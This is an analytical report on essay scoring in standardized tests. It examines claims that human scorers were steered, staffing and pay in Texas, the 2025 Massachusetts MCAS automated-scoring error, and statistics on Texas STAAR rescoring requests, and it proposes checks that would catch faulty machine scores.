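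Scorers often describe fatigue. DiMaggio once worked 23 days in a row because he wanted the overtime, including many nine-hour days on four to five hours' sleep, and he described colleagues struggling to stay awake. His essay can't show how much accuracy suffered. The companies could measure this by comparing each scorer's results on the hidden check papers in the first and last hours of a shift, or on fast and slow days.

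### Did supervisors steer the scores?

The most serious allegation in these accounts is that supervisors told scorers what distribution of scores to produce. Todd Farley, who had spent about 15 years in the industry, makes it in his memoir *Making the Grades* (2009). In a passage that DiMaggio quotes, managers announced that the scoring would have to change because "our numbers don't match up" with what the statisticians had predicted.

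DiMaggio reported the same from his own work. Within a day or two of training, supervisors would tell scorers that their scores were too low and that they should "learn to see more papers as a 4". He understood that scores were meant to match those of earlier years, so if 40 per cent of papers had got a 3 the year before, about 40 per cent should get one again.

If this happened, it was a fault. Suppose 30 per cent of pupils earned a 4 or better last year, and 36 per cent deserve one this year because they write better. A supervisor who holds the figure at 30 per cent gives six pupils in every hundred a lower score than they deserve and hides the improvement.

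A supervisor may also have a legitimate reason to tell scorers that their scores are too low. A state's average rarely moves much in a year, so a sudden drop is a good reason to suspect that scorers have become too harsh. A careful supervisor would then check them against pre-scored papers and correct them only if they were wrong on those. A scorer who heard only "you're scoring too low" couldn't tell whether the correction was based on such a check.

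Pearson replied that it "categorically and strongly rejects" Farley's assertions. It said that Farley had not worked for the company since before the turn of the century and knew nothing about how it scored tests in Texas. It added that 71 per cent of its scorers there had taught for at least a year, that scorers had to pass a daily test of consistency, and that two people read each paper. These sensible safeguards don't answer the allegation, because two well-qualified scorers can agree perfectly after a supervisor has told both to give more 4s. Pearson's point about dates also doesn't apply to DiMaggio, who had worked for the company much more recently.

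Farley has had critics outside the industry too. Ohanian (2009), reviewing his book, worried about "the problem of the unreliable narrator" because Farley boasted of having faked numbers himself. He may therefore exaggerate, but he is also describing something he says he did.

Journalists at City Pages, a Minneapolis newspaper, investigated the local scoring industry in 2011. CJR's *City Pages Goes Behind the Scenes of Standardized Testing* (2011) summarised the process they found as "arbitrary and corruptible". The City Pages article isn't fully independent support, because it also drew attention to an insider's book, according to a blog post about the article, PersonaNonData's *Inside the Educational Testing Sweatshop* (2011).

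Later evidence from Texas suggests that human scorers on at least one test were not steered toward the previous year's results. Zeros on English I essays rose sharply in 2024, and on the essays that both humans and the engine scored, humans gave slightly more zeros for ideas. Scorers trying to reproduce the previous year's distribution would have given far fewer zeros. This doesn't settle what happened in Minnesota in 2010, but it makes it unlikely that scorers are now generally steered to match the previous year's results.

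The allegation still matters for machine scoring, because if supervisors had pushed scorers to give more 4s during a field trial, an engine trained on those scores would also give more 4s. Checking the engine's agreement with the same scorers would not reveal the problem. Farley didn't see engines as a solution. In an article reproduced in the National Education Policy Center's *Should Computers Grade Essays?*, he pointed out that a study favouring them had shown only that they could produce scores similar to human ones.

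### Fewer scorers in Texas

Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023, when people still scored the spring tests, and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Jose Rios, the state's director of student assessment, gave these figures to The Texas Tribune as the new system began.

The Texas Education Agency has since given much larger numbers. A representative told The Austin Chronicle in 2026 that the agency had hired about 15,000 people in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024. The two sets of figures can't both be counts of the same thing, but both show a cut of about two-thirds, which is reasonable given that the engine alone scored 72 per cent of answers.

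The smaller job figures fit the expected saving better. A saving of $15 million to $20 million a year works out to $3,750 to $5,000 per job if divided among 4,000 jobs, close to the value of one of Data Recognition Corporation's eight-week contracts. Divided among 10,000 jobs, it is only $1,500 to $2,000 each, or roughly three weeks' work at $18 an hour, before allowing for the contractor's costs. The larger figure may count people again each time they signed up for another round of testing, or include many who left early. The agency put its actual net saving at about $9.8 million.

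A former scorer for the state told the Chronicle that a fantasy story could get full marks 15 years ago, and that he doubted a scoring engine would reward flowery or unusual writing. He may be right about a few essays, but the rubric has also changed since then, and a human scorer following today's version might mark the story down too.

### A dispute over TOEFL scoring

In 2025, American scorers of the TOEFL speaking section started a petition, *Demand Fairness and Transparency in TOEFL Speaking Scheduling at ETS*, saying that ETS had quietly moved almost all of this work to India. They complained that the company still asked them each month when they were available, then gave them no shifts or cancelled their shifts at short notice.

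ETS told The PIE News that it had decided in late 2024 to hire scorers outside the United States (*US-based TOEFL scorers “shut out” of ETS shifts, petition claims*, 2025). It said it had warned staff in December that their hours might fall, and that all scorers had the same training and monitoring wherever they lived.

The dispute is about speaking, so it isn't direct evidence about essays, but it raises a concern about supervision. Teri Anglim, who had worked on the TOEFL since 2006 and helped train the new scorers, said that leaders had to monitor more people from May 2025, and that keeping track of 24 beginners was "humanly impossible". A group of 24 is at least twice the size of a team at Data Recognition Corporation.

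Anglim also described a German candidate with excellent English who had received two out of four for delivery before Anglim had the score changed. A single case is weak evidence about the new scorers in general, and leaders are there to catch such errors, but a leader with 24 beginners will catch fewer of them. Joseph Martineau of the Center for Assessment had raised the same problem in 2015, when he told Gewertz that he was less worried about the scorers than about finding enough good supervisors.

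### Harder papers for the same pay

In spring 2024, low-confidence essays made up about 65 per cent of the essays that the Texas programme's routing rules sent to its remaining ordinary scorers. If people had scored every essay, the share would have been about a fifth.

Two readers agree less often on such essays, so a scorer who was as good as before would match colleagues on only about 59 per cent of the new mix, down from about 67. A company that judged scorers by the old agreement rate would therefore retrain or dismiss people whose scoring had not got worse. Hidden check papers are a fairer test because every scorer can get the same ones.

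The speed target has a similar problem. Suppose an ordinary essay takes three minutes to score and a doubtful one takes four and a half. A scorer can finish about 18 essays an hour when a fifth of them are doubtful, but only about 15 when 65 per cent are. Pearson said it based its speeds on past experience. If that experience came from years when people read every essay, the target would make scorers rush the essays that need more thought.

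Training may not prepare them well either. According to the Texas Education Agency, the practice and qualification sets are based on approved anchor papers, which educators choose because they show each score clearly. The low-confidence essays that come later are often on the border between two scores, so a trainee could do well on the clear examples and still score these unreliably. A second qualifying set of borderline essays would test the skill the job now requires.

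Pearson's *Associate, Scoring Service*, a job notice for a PTE Academic project from June 2026 to January 2027, says that AI scores most answers and that people will score "outlier responses" the AI couldn't assess. Some of these may not closely match the question and will need "nuanced scoring decisions". Applicants need only a bachelor's degree, basic computer skills and a pass on Pearson's Versant test. The notice doesn't state the pay. Pearson advertised the same work in 2025 as a project of three to four months, so the need for human scorers on this test may be growing.

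Some programmes give harder papers to better scorers. Texas sends essays with unusual scores to experts, and Measurement Incorporated uses experts for the tenth of essays whose scores are least certain. None of the job notices lists higher pay for scoring difficult essays. However, Data Recognition Corporation pays an extra $2 an hour for scoring in Spanish, which shows that a company will pay more for a skill it has trouble finding.

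Giving scorers more time per essay would be fairly cheap. In 2024, two people read each of the 531,613 low-confidence essays in Texas. At $18 an hour, an extra minute per reading would have cost about $320,000 in wages, or roughly 3 per cent of the state's net saving from automation.

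## The Massachusetts scoring error of 2025

In July 2025, a teacher in Massachusetts noticed that some machine-scored essays on the MCAS, the state's school tests, had scores that didn't match the writing. The state's education department (DESE) later said that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had been scored wrongly, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a report on the news site Boston.com.

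### How a teacher found the error

The teacher, who worked at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, looked at three essays. The scores on two seemed to be off by one and two points, differences that could easily arise between two trained scorers. The third had a score of zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

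Schools can make this comparison because DESE gives them early results. *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (Cullen and Kelley, 2025), a training session for schools, explains that the early files include pupils' scores on each question and some of their essays. DESE planned to release all the high-school essays but only about half of those from grades 3 to 8, so teachers couldn't have compared the score with the writing for the rest.

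Cognia, the state's testing contractor, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. DESE also reported a second check of the score distributions of randomly selected batches. It said the problem was resolved in early August, about three weeks after the teacher raised it. The wrong scores had stood for longer, possibly since June.

Schools could use the early results for summer planning, so a wrong score might have affected a decision about a pupil. But the scores were corrected before the official results came out. In *2025 Assessment and Accountability Results*, Martinez (2025) told the state education board that he would release the official results on 30 September. DESE confirmed the error to the press about two weeks before that date, after the television station NBC10 had reported it.

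DESE credited its "discrepancy period", when districts can report problems with preliminary results, but this is only partly right. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) sets the period at 6 to 11 August, weeks after the teacher spoke up. The examples that Cullen and Kelley gave districts were administrative, such as missing results and wrong pupil numbers. DESE deserves credit for letting teachers see the essays, but it didn't instruct them to check the engine.

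The department's figures are not quite consistent either. It said the error affected an average of one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is almost ten essays per district. Even if every affected pupil had two wrong scores, the average would be about five pupils per district. The department may have meant one or two per school.

It described the cause only as "a technical issue". According to a newsletter from the vendor ClassCloud, Crocker-Roberge reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the engine had taken off points without good reason, for example when pupils quoted the passage without quotation marks. This account is second-hand, and the company has a commercial interest. If it's accurate, part of the problem was how the engine judged writing, though missing quotation marks alone could hardly turn a six into a zero.

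The speed of the repair suggests a fault in processing. Rereading 750,000 essays in three weeks would have been an enormous job, so the 1,400 probably had something in common that the company could search for, such as an error code or the time the engine scored them.

### Which company was responsible

World Journal attributed the Massachusetts scoring engine to Cambium, but the state's documents contradict this. In *Update on MCAS Contract*, Johnston (2024) told the board that Cognia had won a five-year, $179.6 million contract, starting in July 2024, for every part of the tests, including scoring. The only subcontractor he named was eMetric, which handled online testing, according to Massachusetts DESE (2024).

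The engine belongs to Measurement Incorporated, whose *Clients* lists the MCAS from 2024 onwards. Rhode Island licenses the Massachusetts tests for grades 3 to 8 as RICAS. According to Cognia and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026), the two states use identical scoring procedures, and people score both states' answers in a single pool. Measurement Incorporated scored the 2025 essays with the current version of Project Essay Grade.

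Cognia was responsible to the state, and Measurement Incorporated ran the scoring engine. It isn't publicly known which company made the mistake. Pupils typed their essays on eMetric's platform, and Cognia sent them to Measurement Incorporated and received the scores back, so the error could have occurred at several points. Spring 2025 was also the first spring under the new contract, with new testing and scoring platforms. It is still unclear whether the error also affected pupils in Rhode Island.

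### Which essays the engine passes to people

DESE had been considering automated scoring since at least 2018, partly to return results sooner, as the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) shows. Since a person also scores every essay in grade 10, routing matters only in grades 3 to 8. The technical report gives these rules for those grades:

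| Type of essay | What happens |
|---|---|
| Blank | Automatic "blank" code |
| Too much copied text, off topic or too little English | Expert scorer reads it |
| Language that suggests the pupil is in crisis | Person reads it |
| More than 30,000 characters, or a processing error | Person reads it |
| Among the tenth with the lowest confidence values | Expert scorer reads it |
| All others | Engine's score stands |

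These rules are more cautious than those in Texas, where an essay with too much copied text automatically gets a zero. Under the Massachusetts rules, a person reads every unusual essay except a blank one. The essay in Lowell may have gotten a zero because its text was lost on the way to the engine, which then treated it as blank. DESE hasn't confirmed this or ruled it out.

The sources disagree about what the human tenth is for. Massachusetts DESE calls it a "read-behind", and a spokesperson told Boston.com that people score 10 per cent of essays to compare their scores with the engine's. In the technical report, the tenth consists of the essays with the lowest confidence values, and the expert's score replaces the engine's. A footnote adds that the process "yields no paired human–machine scores". (This is odd, because the engine scores those essays before the experts do.)

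Both accounts probably describe the same tenth of essays. If so, Massachusetts had no random check of the engine in grades 3 to 8, and the low-confidence essays that people read were unlikely to reveal this fault. Such essays tend to be on the border between two scores, whereas the engine could assign high confidence to a zero for an essay that deserved a six.

### What a random tenth would have contained

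If people had instead read a random tenth of all 750,000 essays, their sample of 75,000 would have included about 140 with faulty scores. Chance could have made that number 120 or 160, but the probability of finding none is practically zero. A random sample of only 1,600 essays would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty score.

The fault could still have gone unnoticed, because agencies usually judge an engine by its average agreement with people. The 140 essays make up 0.19 per cent of the sample, so they could lower exact agreement by at most 0.19 percentage points. If the engine and the scorers normally agreed on half of the essays, the drop would be about 0.09 points, which is about half the sampling error of 0.18 points for a sample this size.

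The table shows how other measures would change if all 140 essays had been misscored as badly as the worst one in Lowell, which received a zero from the engine and a six from a human. The starting values are invented, on the assumption that scores have a standard deviation of two points and that ordinary disagreement produces a gap of five or more points on one essay in 5,000.

| Measure on 75,000 essays | Without the fault | With the fault |
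|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| QWK | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| SMD | 0 | 0.006 |
| Gaps of five or more points | 15 | 155 |

None of the first three changes would cause concern. Before Measurement Incorporated uses a model, it requires a QWK of at least 0.65 and no more than 0.10 below the human level, and an SMD under 0.15. The engine would have to change 5 per cent of all essays, or 37,500, from a six to a zero to reach the SMD limit.

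Testing the engine beforehand wouldn't have helped much either. If the fault was in the model and affected one essay in 536, the company's usual test set of about 300 unseen essays would more likely than not have included no affected essays. A fault in live processing wouldn't have shown up in that test.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that a 90–10 split between machine and human scoring might not be enough for high-stakes results. If people had read a random fifth of the essays, they would have seen about 280 faulty scores and could have corrected them. But the faulty essays would still have made up 0.19 per cent of the sample, so the agreement rate would have fallen by the same small amount as before.

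### Checks that would have shown the fault

The last row of the table suggests a better check, which is to flag every essay with a very large gap between the human score and the engine's. A supervisor would read each flagged essay and find out why the scores differed. This would work even if only 14 of the 140 essays had gaps that large, because the supervisor would still find good essays with a score of zero, and a few would be enough to justify a search for others.

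Checking each essay question separately would help if the fault was concentrated in one question. Pupils in grades 3 and 4 write one essay and those in grades 5 to 8 and 10 write two, which makes 12 questions with about 62,500 essays each. If all 1,400 faulty scores were on one question, they would be 2.2 per cent of its essays. Exact agreement on that question would fall by only about 1.1 points, but under the same assumptions, QWK would fall from 0.85 to about 0.75. If the faults were spread evenly over the 12 questions, none would stand out.

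Counting the zeros in each batch requires no human reading. Suppose the engine scores essays in batches of 5,000, and about 500 essays in each batch normally get zero. If the fault produced 1,400 false zeros across five batches, the count in each would rise to about 780. Chance alone would rarely move it by more than 40. The check would therefore work well for a fault that lasted an afternoon. A fault that persisted all season would add only nine or ten zeros to each batch, too few for anyone to notice.

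Comparing schools looks less promising. With about ten faulty essays per affected district, most schools would have had only a few.

The agency could also compare each essay score with the pupil's other answers. On Rhode Island's 2025 tests, scores on the two parts of the essay rubric had an average correlation of 0.72 to 0.83 with the whole test, depending on the grade. In grades 3 and 4, machine-scored questions account for 34 of the 44 points. If a pupil gets 30 of those 34 points but a zero on the essay, a person should read the essay.

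This comparison would be especially useful in grade 3, where a false zero is easy to overlook. Rhode Island's third-graders earned on average only 23 per cent of the available essay points, so low scores were common. The comparison would also flag strong pupils who wrote almost nothing, but a scorer could deal with their essays in seconds.

### A small share of the essays

DESE stressed that the error had affected few essays and had been fixed. Both points are fair. The fix came before the official results, so the error probably did little harm to pupils and schools.

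Human scoring also supports the state's defence. People score the short reading answers in grades 3 and 4 without the engine, on a scale of up to three points. When two people scored the same answer, they differed by more than one point on about 3 per cent of answers in grade 3 and 6 per cent in grade 4. Disagreements of that size were at least 17 times as common as the engine's scoring error. The grade 4 scorers' QWK was 0.61 and their SMD was 0.19, so they would have failed two of the tests that Measurement Incorporated sets for its engine.

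However, reading answers aren't essays, and a two-point disagreement is a much smaller mistake than giving zero to an essay that deserved six. If the Lowell essay came from grade 3 or 4, the pupil lost six of the test's 44 points because of the error. A person who read the essay would have been very unlikely to give it zero.

The critics' stronger point, which ClassCloud stresses, is that a teacher found the error, not the contractor or the state. Kang, in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, objects that DESE looks at only 10 per cent of pupils' work while schools bear the consequences of the scores. More human reading would have caught more of these essays, and in grade 10, where a person scores every essay, a false zero would at least appear beside a human score. But the low share of human reading doesn't fully explain why nobody at the companies or DESE noticed the fault,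 because a check of individual scores could have exposed it with far fewer readings than people already did.

Cognia traced the problem beyond the essays that Lowell had reported, so the repair meets the test of correction if the count of 1,400 is complete. DESE hasn't explained how the company arrived at that count.

### The checks since 2025

DESE doesn't appear to have announced any change to its checks on essay scoring. It updated its public description of the procedure on 26 September 2025, nine days after the Boston.com report, and still said that people read 10 per cent of essays in grades 3 to 8. The headings in its *Student Assessment Updates* from November 2025 to autumn 2026 don't mention a new check, though DESE could have announced one under a general heading such as "MCAS English Language Arts (ELA) Updates" in December 2025. In their January 2026 scoring chapter, Cognia and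 the Rhode Island department described "multiple layers of quality assurance" but didn't mention the Massachusetts error.

The discrepancy period remained short in 2026, running from 5 to 10 August. Under the Massachusetts DESE schedule for that year, corrections reported after the deadline, including those for false zeros, don't appear in pupils' reports or the official school results.

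## Rescoring on request in Texas, 2024 to 2026

Texas handles complaints about scores one paper at a time, whereas in Massachusetts one teacher's complaint led the contractor to correct about 1,400 scores. A Texas district that disagrees with a pupil's score can ask for a person to rescore the writing. The state received 64,489 such requests for the reading tests of spring 2026, up from 2,758 two years earlier. These requests provide a form of oversight because people outside the Texas Education Agency choose which papers are read again. They are much less useful for measuring the engine's accuracy because the papers are not a random sample.

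### The zeros of December 2023

Distrust of the engine began with its first use, on the high-school tests of December 2023. Almost 80 per cent of written answers on the English II test got zero, according to the Defender Network, compared with about 25 per cent in spring 2023, when people scored everything. Most pupils who take STAAR in December are retaking it after a low score. The agency told The Texas Tribune (2024) that this difference in who took the test, not hybrid scoring, explained the change.

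That explanation did not fit Lewisville, a suburban district near Dallas where some high-school pupils take the test for the first time in December. Its superintendent, Lori Rapp, reported a "drastic increase" in zeros and said the district could not tell whether the question or the engine had caused it.

The agency also pointed to the new rubric. Before the 2023 redesign, the lowest score for a scorable essay was 2, and only blank or otherwise unscorable essays got zero. Lewisville's previous December results came from the old rubric, so comparing the two Decembers doesn't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the engine.

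| Test | Most pupils | Rubric | Scored by | Zeros in English II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Retaking | Old | People | Unscorable answers only |
| Spring 2023 | First attempt | New | People | 25% |
| December 2023 | Retaking | New | Engine and people | Almost 80% |
| Spring 2024 | First attempt | New | Engine and people | 31% |

The two spring tests are the fairest comparison because they had the same rubric and a similar mix of pupils. Zeros in English II rose by six percentage points between them, far less than the jump in December. The engine therefore probably did not cause most of the December zeros, although the questions also differed.

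The spring 2024 results brought new complaints. In Dallas, the share of fifth-graders with a zero on the essay rose from 25 to 49 per cent. Jose Rios of the Texas Education Agency told WFAA, a Dallas television station, that zeros had fallen statewide in grades 3 and 4, and that a fault in the scoring engine would have to appear consistently across grades.

This argument is weak because, as Rios's colleague Chris Rozunick had told the San Antonio Report, the developers train the engine separately on each question. One model could easily be too harsh while another is too lenient. A better defence came from Marion, an outside testing expert, who told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that zeros seemed to have risen on both human-graded and computer-graded tests.

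In a March 2024 letter, the Texas Education Agency offered district testing coordinators appointments to read the December essays that had scored zero, but staff at the appointments would not answer questions about the scoring or take rescore requests. A district that disagreed with a zero had to use the ordinary appeal. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* (2024) maintains that the zeros were appropriate because students had written off topic or not answered the question.

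### From 2,758 requests to 64,489

The figures for 2024 and 2026 come from a Texas Tribune report carried by KSAT, a San Antonio television station. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives the number of scores raised in 2025, when the agency was still processing the requests.

| Reading tests | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
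| Spring 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by late July | About 28% |
| Spring 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

The 21 per cent is correct only if both 2026 figures count the same papers. Besides rescoring essays on request, the agency now automatically rescores those of pupils who narrowly miss a higher performance level, and the Tribune report doesn't specify whether the 13,300 includes any of these automatic rescores.

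The total probably excludes automatic rescores, because there must have been many of them. Northside, a San Antonio district, told KSAT that they affected 23 per cent of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8. If the statewide share was only 8 per cent, about 250,000 of the 3.2 million tests went to human scorers automatically. With those included, the 13,300 raised scores would be only about 4 per cent of all papers rescored, which is hard to reconcile with what districts reported. If the total does include some automatic rescores, the success rate for requests was below 21 per cent.

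Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, said requests grew because superintendents heard about the process from each other and from the press. Rachel White, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, took the growth as a sign that teachers increasingly disagree with the scores. Both may be right, but the lower success rate in 2026 fits Matney's explanation a little better, since districts that submit more papers will include weaker cases.

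Results varied widely between districts:

| District | Year | Papers submitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2024 | More than 4,600 answers | About 43% raised |
| Dallas | 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% raised |
| Dallas | 2026 | More than 5,100 tests | 34% raised |
| Alpine | 2025 | 79 tests | About 37% raised |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, grades 3–8 | 2026 | 452 tests | 133 changed (29%) |
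| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, English I and II | 2026 | 145 tests | 11 changed (8%) |
| Somerset | 2026 | 4 tests | 3 raised |
| Northside | 2026 | 60 tests | 3 reached a higher performance level |

Dallas counted more answers in 2024 than the whole state counted requests, so one request must be able to cover several answers. The 43 per cent is therefore not comparable with the later figures. Northside counted only pupils who reached a higher level, so other scores among its 60 may have risen, but not by enough to change the pupil's level.

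According to the agency, nearly 90 per cent of the districts and charter networks that asked for rescoring in 2026 had at least one score raised. The share can be this high even if most rescored papers get no increase, because a district that submits ten papers, each with a 21 per cent chance of a rise, has a 90 per cent chance of at least one.

### Who had given the scores that rose

People had given 42 per cent of the scores that rose on rescoring in 2026, and the engine 58 per cent. People initially score only about a quarter of answers, so at first sight their scores seem to need correcting more often than the engine's.

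The comparison depends on how many of the 64,489 requests were about human scores, which the published figures don't reveal. Three assumptions give three different answers:

| Requests about human scores | Human scores raised | Engine scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 16% |
| 42% | 21% | 21% |
| 60% | 14% | 30% |

Districts chose papers to submit for reasons such as a surprising zero or a pupil close to the next level. Either reason could have made them more likely to submit papers scored by one kind of scorer. If it did not, the first row would be about right.

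Even the true percentages wouldn't show whether the engine or human readers err more. Human readers score most of the essays that are hard for the engine, and they also agree with each other less often on these. So a second reading will change more of their scores, even if the first reader did the job well.

The automatic rescores could provide better evidence, because districts don't choose them. The Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* says that districts receive the original and new scores for each of these essays, so the agency must have the full set. It could compare how often human and engine scores rose after rescoring among essays with the same original score. It would still have to separate the essays randomly assigned to human scorers from those sent to them because the engine was unsure.

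### Scores that can only rise

Under the agency's rules, a rescore in Texas can raise a pupil's score but cannot lower it. This protects pupils who appeal, but it also means that some correct scores will rise.

Suppose 1,000 essays have fair first scores, and an equally good second reader scores 200 of them higher, 600 the same and 200 lower. If the second score always counted, 200 pupils would gain, 200 would lose and the average would stay the same. In Texas, the 200 gain and nobody loses, so 20 per cent of the scores rise by chance and the average rises too.

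The statewide rate in 2026 was almost the same, at about 21 per cent. The 20 per cent in the example is invented, but real disagreement is at least that common. In grade 10 in 2024, the engine and human readers gave different totals for ideas on about half of the randomly sampled essays. If the human total was higher in half of those cases, about a quarter of the scores would rise even if the conventions scores stayed the same.

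The overall rate is therefore not evidence that the first scores were faulty. It is even a little low, given that districts presumably try to submit essays whose scores will rise. This may be because districts often choose pupils who are near the next level, whether or not their essays look underscored. Rescorers may also leave a score alone unless they find a clear reason to change it.

A Texas court reached a similar conclusion in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued the education commissioner over STAAR. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". This is true of a single essay, but across thousands, a rate of disagreement well above what chance could produce would be evidence of a fault in the first scores.

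Lewisville's rescoring results from before the engine provide a rough human baseline. In its December tests before spring 2016, 17 per cent of English I pupils got zero on short written answers, double the previous rate. Michels reports in *Test Score Woes in Lewisville Could Signal More STAAR Trouble Across Texas* that the district sent 162 tests back to ETS, then the state's contractor, and 33 (20 per cent) of the scores rose. Kevin Rogers, the district's superintendent at the time, later gave a total of 326 out of 964 (34 per cent) in *Reject Texas Education Agency Ratings*.

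Those rates are about the same as the 2026 rates for the state and Dallas, and people had given all the first scores. They are an imperfect baseline because some of the zeros were real mistakes. The Texas Tribune (2018) listed those zeros among the scoring and online-testing errors for which ETS paid a $5.7 million penalty. Still, a district can't infer that the engine is the cause when a third of its appeals succeed.

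### Third grade in 2025

The third-grade results are much harder to attribute to chance. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85 per cent received higher scores. Nearly 40 per cent rose by at least four points on the ten-point scale. Across the state, scores rose on about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests districts submitted.

If second readings are as likely to be lower as higher, no more than half of a random set of scores can rise. Dallas may have chosen its papers well, for example by having teachers read the essays that got zero and submit only the good ones. But good selection by one district can't easily account for a rate of 70 per cent across the state, when the rate for all grades that year was 28 per cent.

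The four-point rises can result from a disagreement of only one step on the ideas scale. An essay that gets zero for ideas also gets zero for conventions, and the total is the sum of two readers' scores. If an essay first scored zero and two rescorers each give it 1 for ideas and 1 for conventions, its total rises to 4, a gain of 40 per cent of the available points.

Rises like this would be most common in a grade with many zeros. In 2024 the engine gave almost 16 per cent of third-grade essays an automatic zero that nobody reviewed. If in 2025 it also gave unreviewed zeros to essays with enough original writing to earn a point, appeals would have produced the pattern seen in Dallas. This is a guess, because the newspaper's figures don't show the first scores or who gave them.

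Dallas's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, asked, "What happened in third grade?" The agency's general reply to complaints that summer, in a letter to Alpine's superintendent, was that writing scores vary and that districts usually appeal only when a higher score is reasonably likely. That explains the statewide 28 per cent fairly well but explains the third-grade results poorly.

### The fee and the pupils near a cut-off

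According to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, a manual for testing coordinators, a district pays $50 for each request that doesn't improve the score, and must give a purchase order number before the agency will process the request. Kelly Kovacs, an official in the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City district, told the San Antonio Report that the fee is probably meant to stop districts from sending everything back. Rios said the fee had nothing to do with the engine and "was always the case". There was a fee in 2016, but it was $25.

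The cost of each raised score depends on how many requests fail. At Dallas's 2026 rate, a district pays for about two failed requests per raised score, or roughly $97. For Schertz-Cibolo's English I and II requests, the cost was about $610 per raised score. If the agency charged for every unchanged score in 2026, districts owed around $2.6 million in total. That is 13 to 17 per cent of the $15 million to $20 million that the agency says automated scoring saves each year.

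Texas now rescores some pupils' writing automatically and free of charge. House Bill 8, which the Legislature passed in 2025, requires the Texas Education Agency to rescore the writing if one more point would take the pupil to the next performance level. The requirement takes effect in 2027–28, according to *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, but the agency introduced the practice early, with the December 2025 tests (Texas Education Agency, 2026).

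This changed which papers districts pay to have rescored. One district official told the Tribune that the district submitted tests from pupils who were two points short of a level, because the state was already rescoring those who were one point short. Somerset found that the automatic process had already covered most of the essays its schools had flagged. Northside used a statistical model to find schools where more rescoring might help, and submitted tests from only one school. North East, another San Antonio district, submitted none because it decided that rescoring would not help its scores or ratings.

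Rereading only the papers just below a cut-off increases the number of pupils who pass. Suppose 1,000 pupils fall one point short and another 1,000 pass with no points to spare, and second readings would move 20 per cent of each group up and 20 per cent down. If the agency rereads only the first group, 200 more pupils pass, and the 200 in the second group who would have dropped below the line still pass.

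There is a good case for rescoring on request where the result affects a pupil directly, because wrongly failing a pupil does much more harm than passing one by luck. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 rescored tests received higher scores in 2025, and seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing. Some of them avoided a remedial class, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

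School ratings are different because they are supposed to compare schools. Dallas estimated that automatic and requested rescores together improved the ratings of five of its schools in 2026, four from C to B and one from D to C. In Texas, five failing years in a row at one school can lead to a state takeover. If many of the rises are due to chance, a school's rating depends partly on how many papers its district submits for rescoring.

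A rescore must also arrive before the data verification window closes to count in the school's rating. Later changes still count for the pupil. Arlington submitted its requests in June 2025. In late July, the agency told the district that a problem on the agency's side would keep the new scores out of that year's ratings, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Arlington planned to appeal.

### Who appeals

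More than 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks asked for rescoring in 2026. The work and knowledge required are probably a bigger obstacle for the rest than the fee. Alpine, which has about 900 pupils, submitted 79 tests in 2025 and would have owed about $2,500 for those whose scores didn't change. But someone had to know how the process worked, read the essays and decide which were worth the risk, all in the weeks after the results arrived.

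A parent can ask for a rescore, but the district's testing coordinator has to submit the request. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson, doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on a second opinion. Unless a pupil's score falls just below a cut-off, the chance of a second reading depends largely on the district. Two pupils with identical essays and first scores can get different results because only one pupil's district appealed.

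The agency stresses that few scores change. The Tribune put the share in 2026 at less than half a per cent of open-ended answers on the reading tests. That share is not an error rate, because districts appealed only about 2 per cent of the tests. If a second reading raised 21 per cent of all 3.2 million scores, around 670,000 pupils would get higher scores, and a similar number would get lower ones if the differences are mostly random.

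### Pupils who did not appeal

An appeal can expose a fault that affects other pupils, as the complaint in Lowell did. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring if an engine doesn't replicate human scoring well enough, then has the engine reprogrammed and rescores every affected answer. That policy relies on comparisons made during scoring, whereas appeals arrive after the results are out.

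When rescoring raised an essay's score, the agency does not appear to have looked for similar essays to check. In the accounts of 2025 and 2026, the essay scores that changed belonged to pupils whose districts had asked for rescoring or who qualified for it automatically. The automatic rule helps pupils whose districts never appeal, but it selects them by their total score, not by whether their essays resemble one that the engine got wrong.

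The third-grade results of 2025 would have justified checking essays that had scored zero and that nobody had appealed. The agency could have picked 1,000 of these third-grade essays at random and had two people read each one. At 20 essays an hour and $18 an hour, the 2,000 readings would have cost about $1,800 in wages. If a substantial share of the essays had deserved points, the agency could then have rescored the remaining zeros in that grade.

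Texas already makes general corrections for another kind of question. In September 2026, about 27,200 pupils in grades 6 to 8 and English I gained credit on "text entry" questions, which ask for a number, a word or a short phrase. The Texas Tribune's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* shows that the engine had not scored any of these answers, so the correction is not evidence about the engine's accuracy. The correction is also separate from the 13,300 scores raised on appeal.

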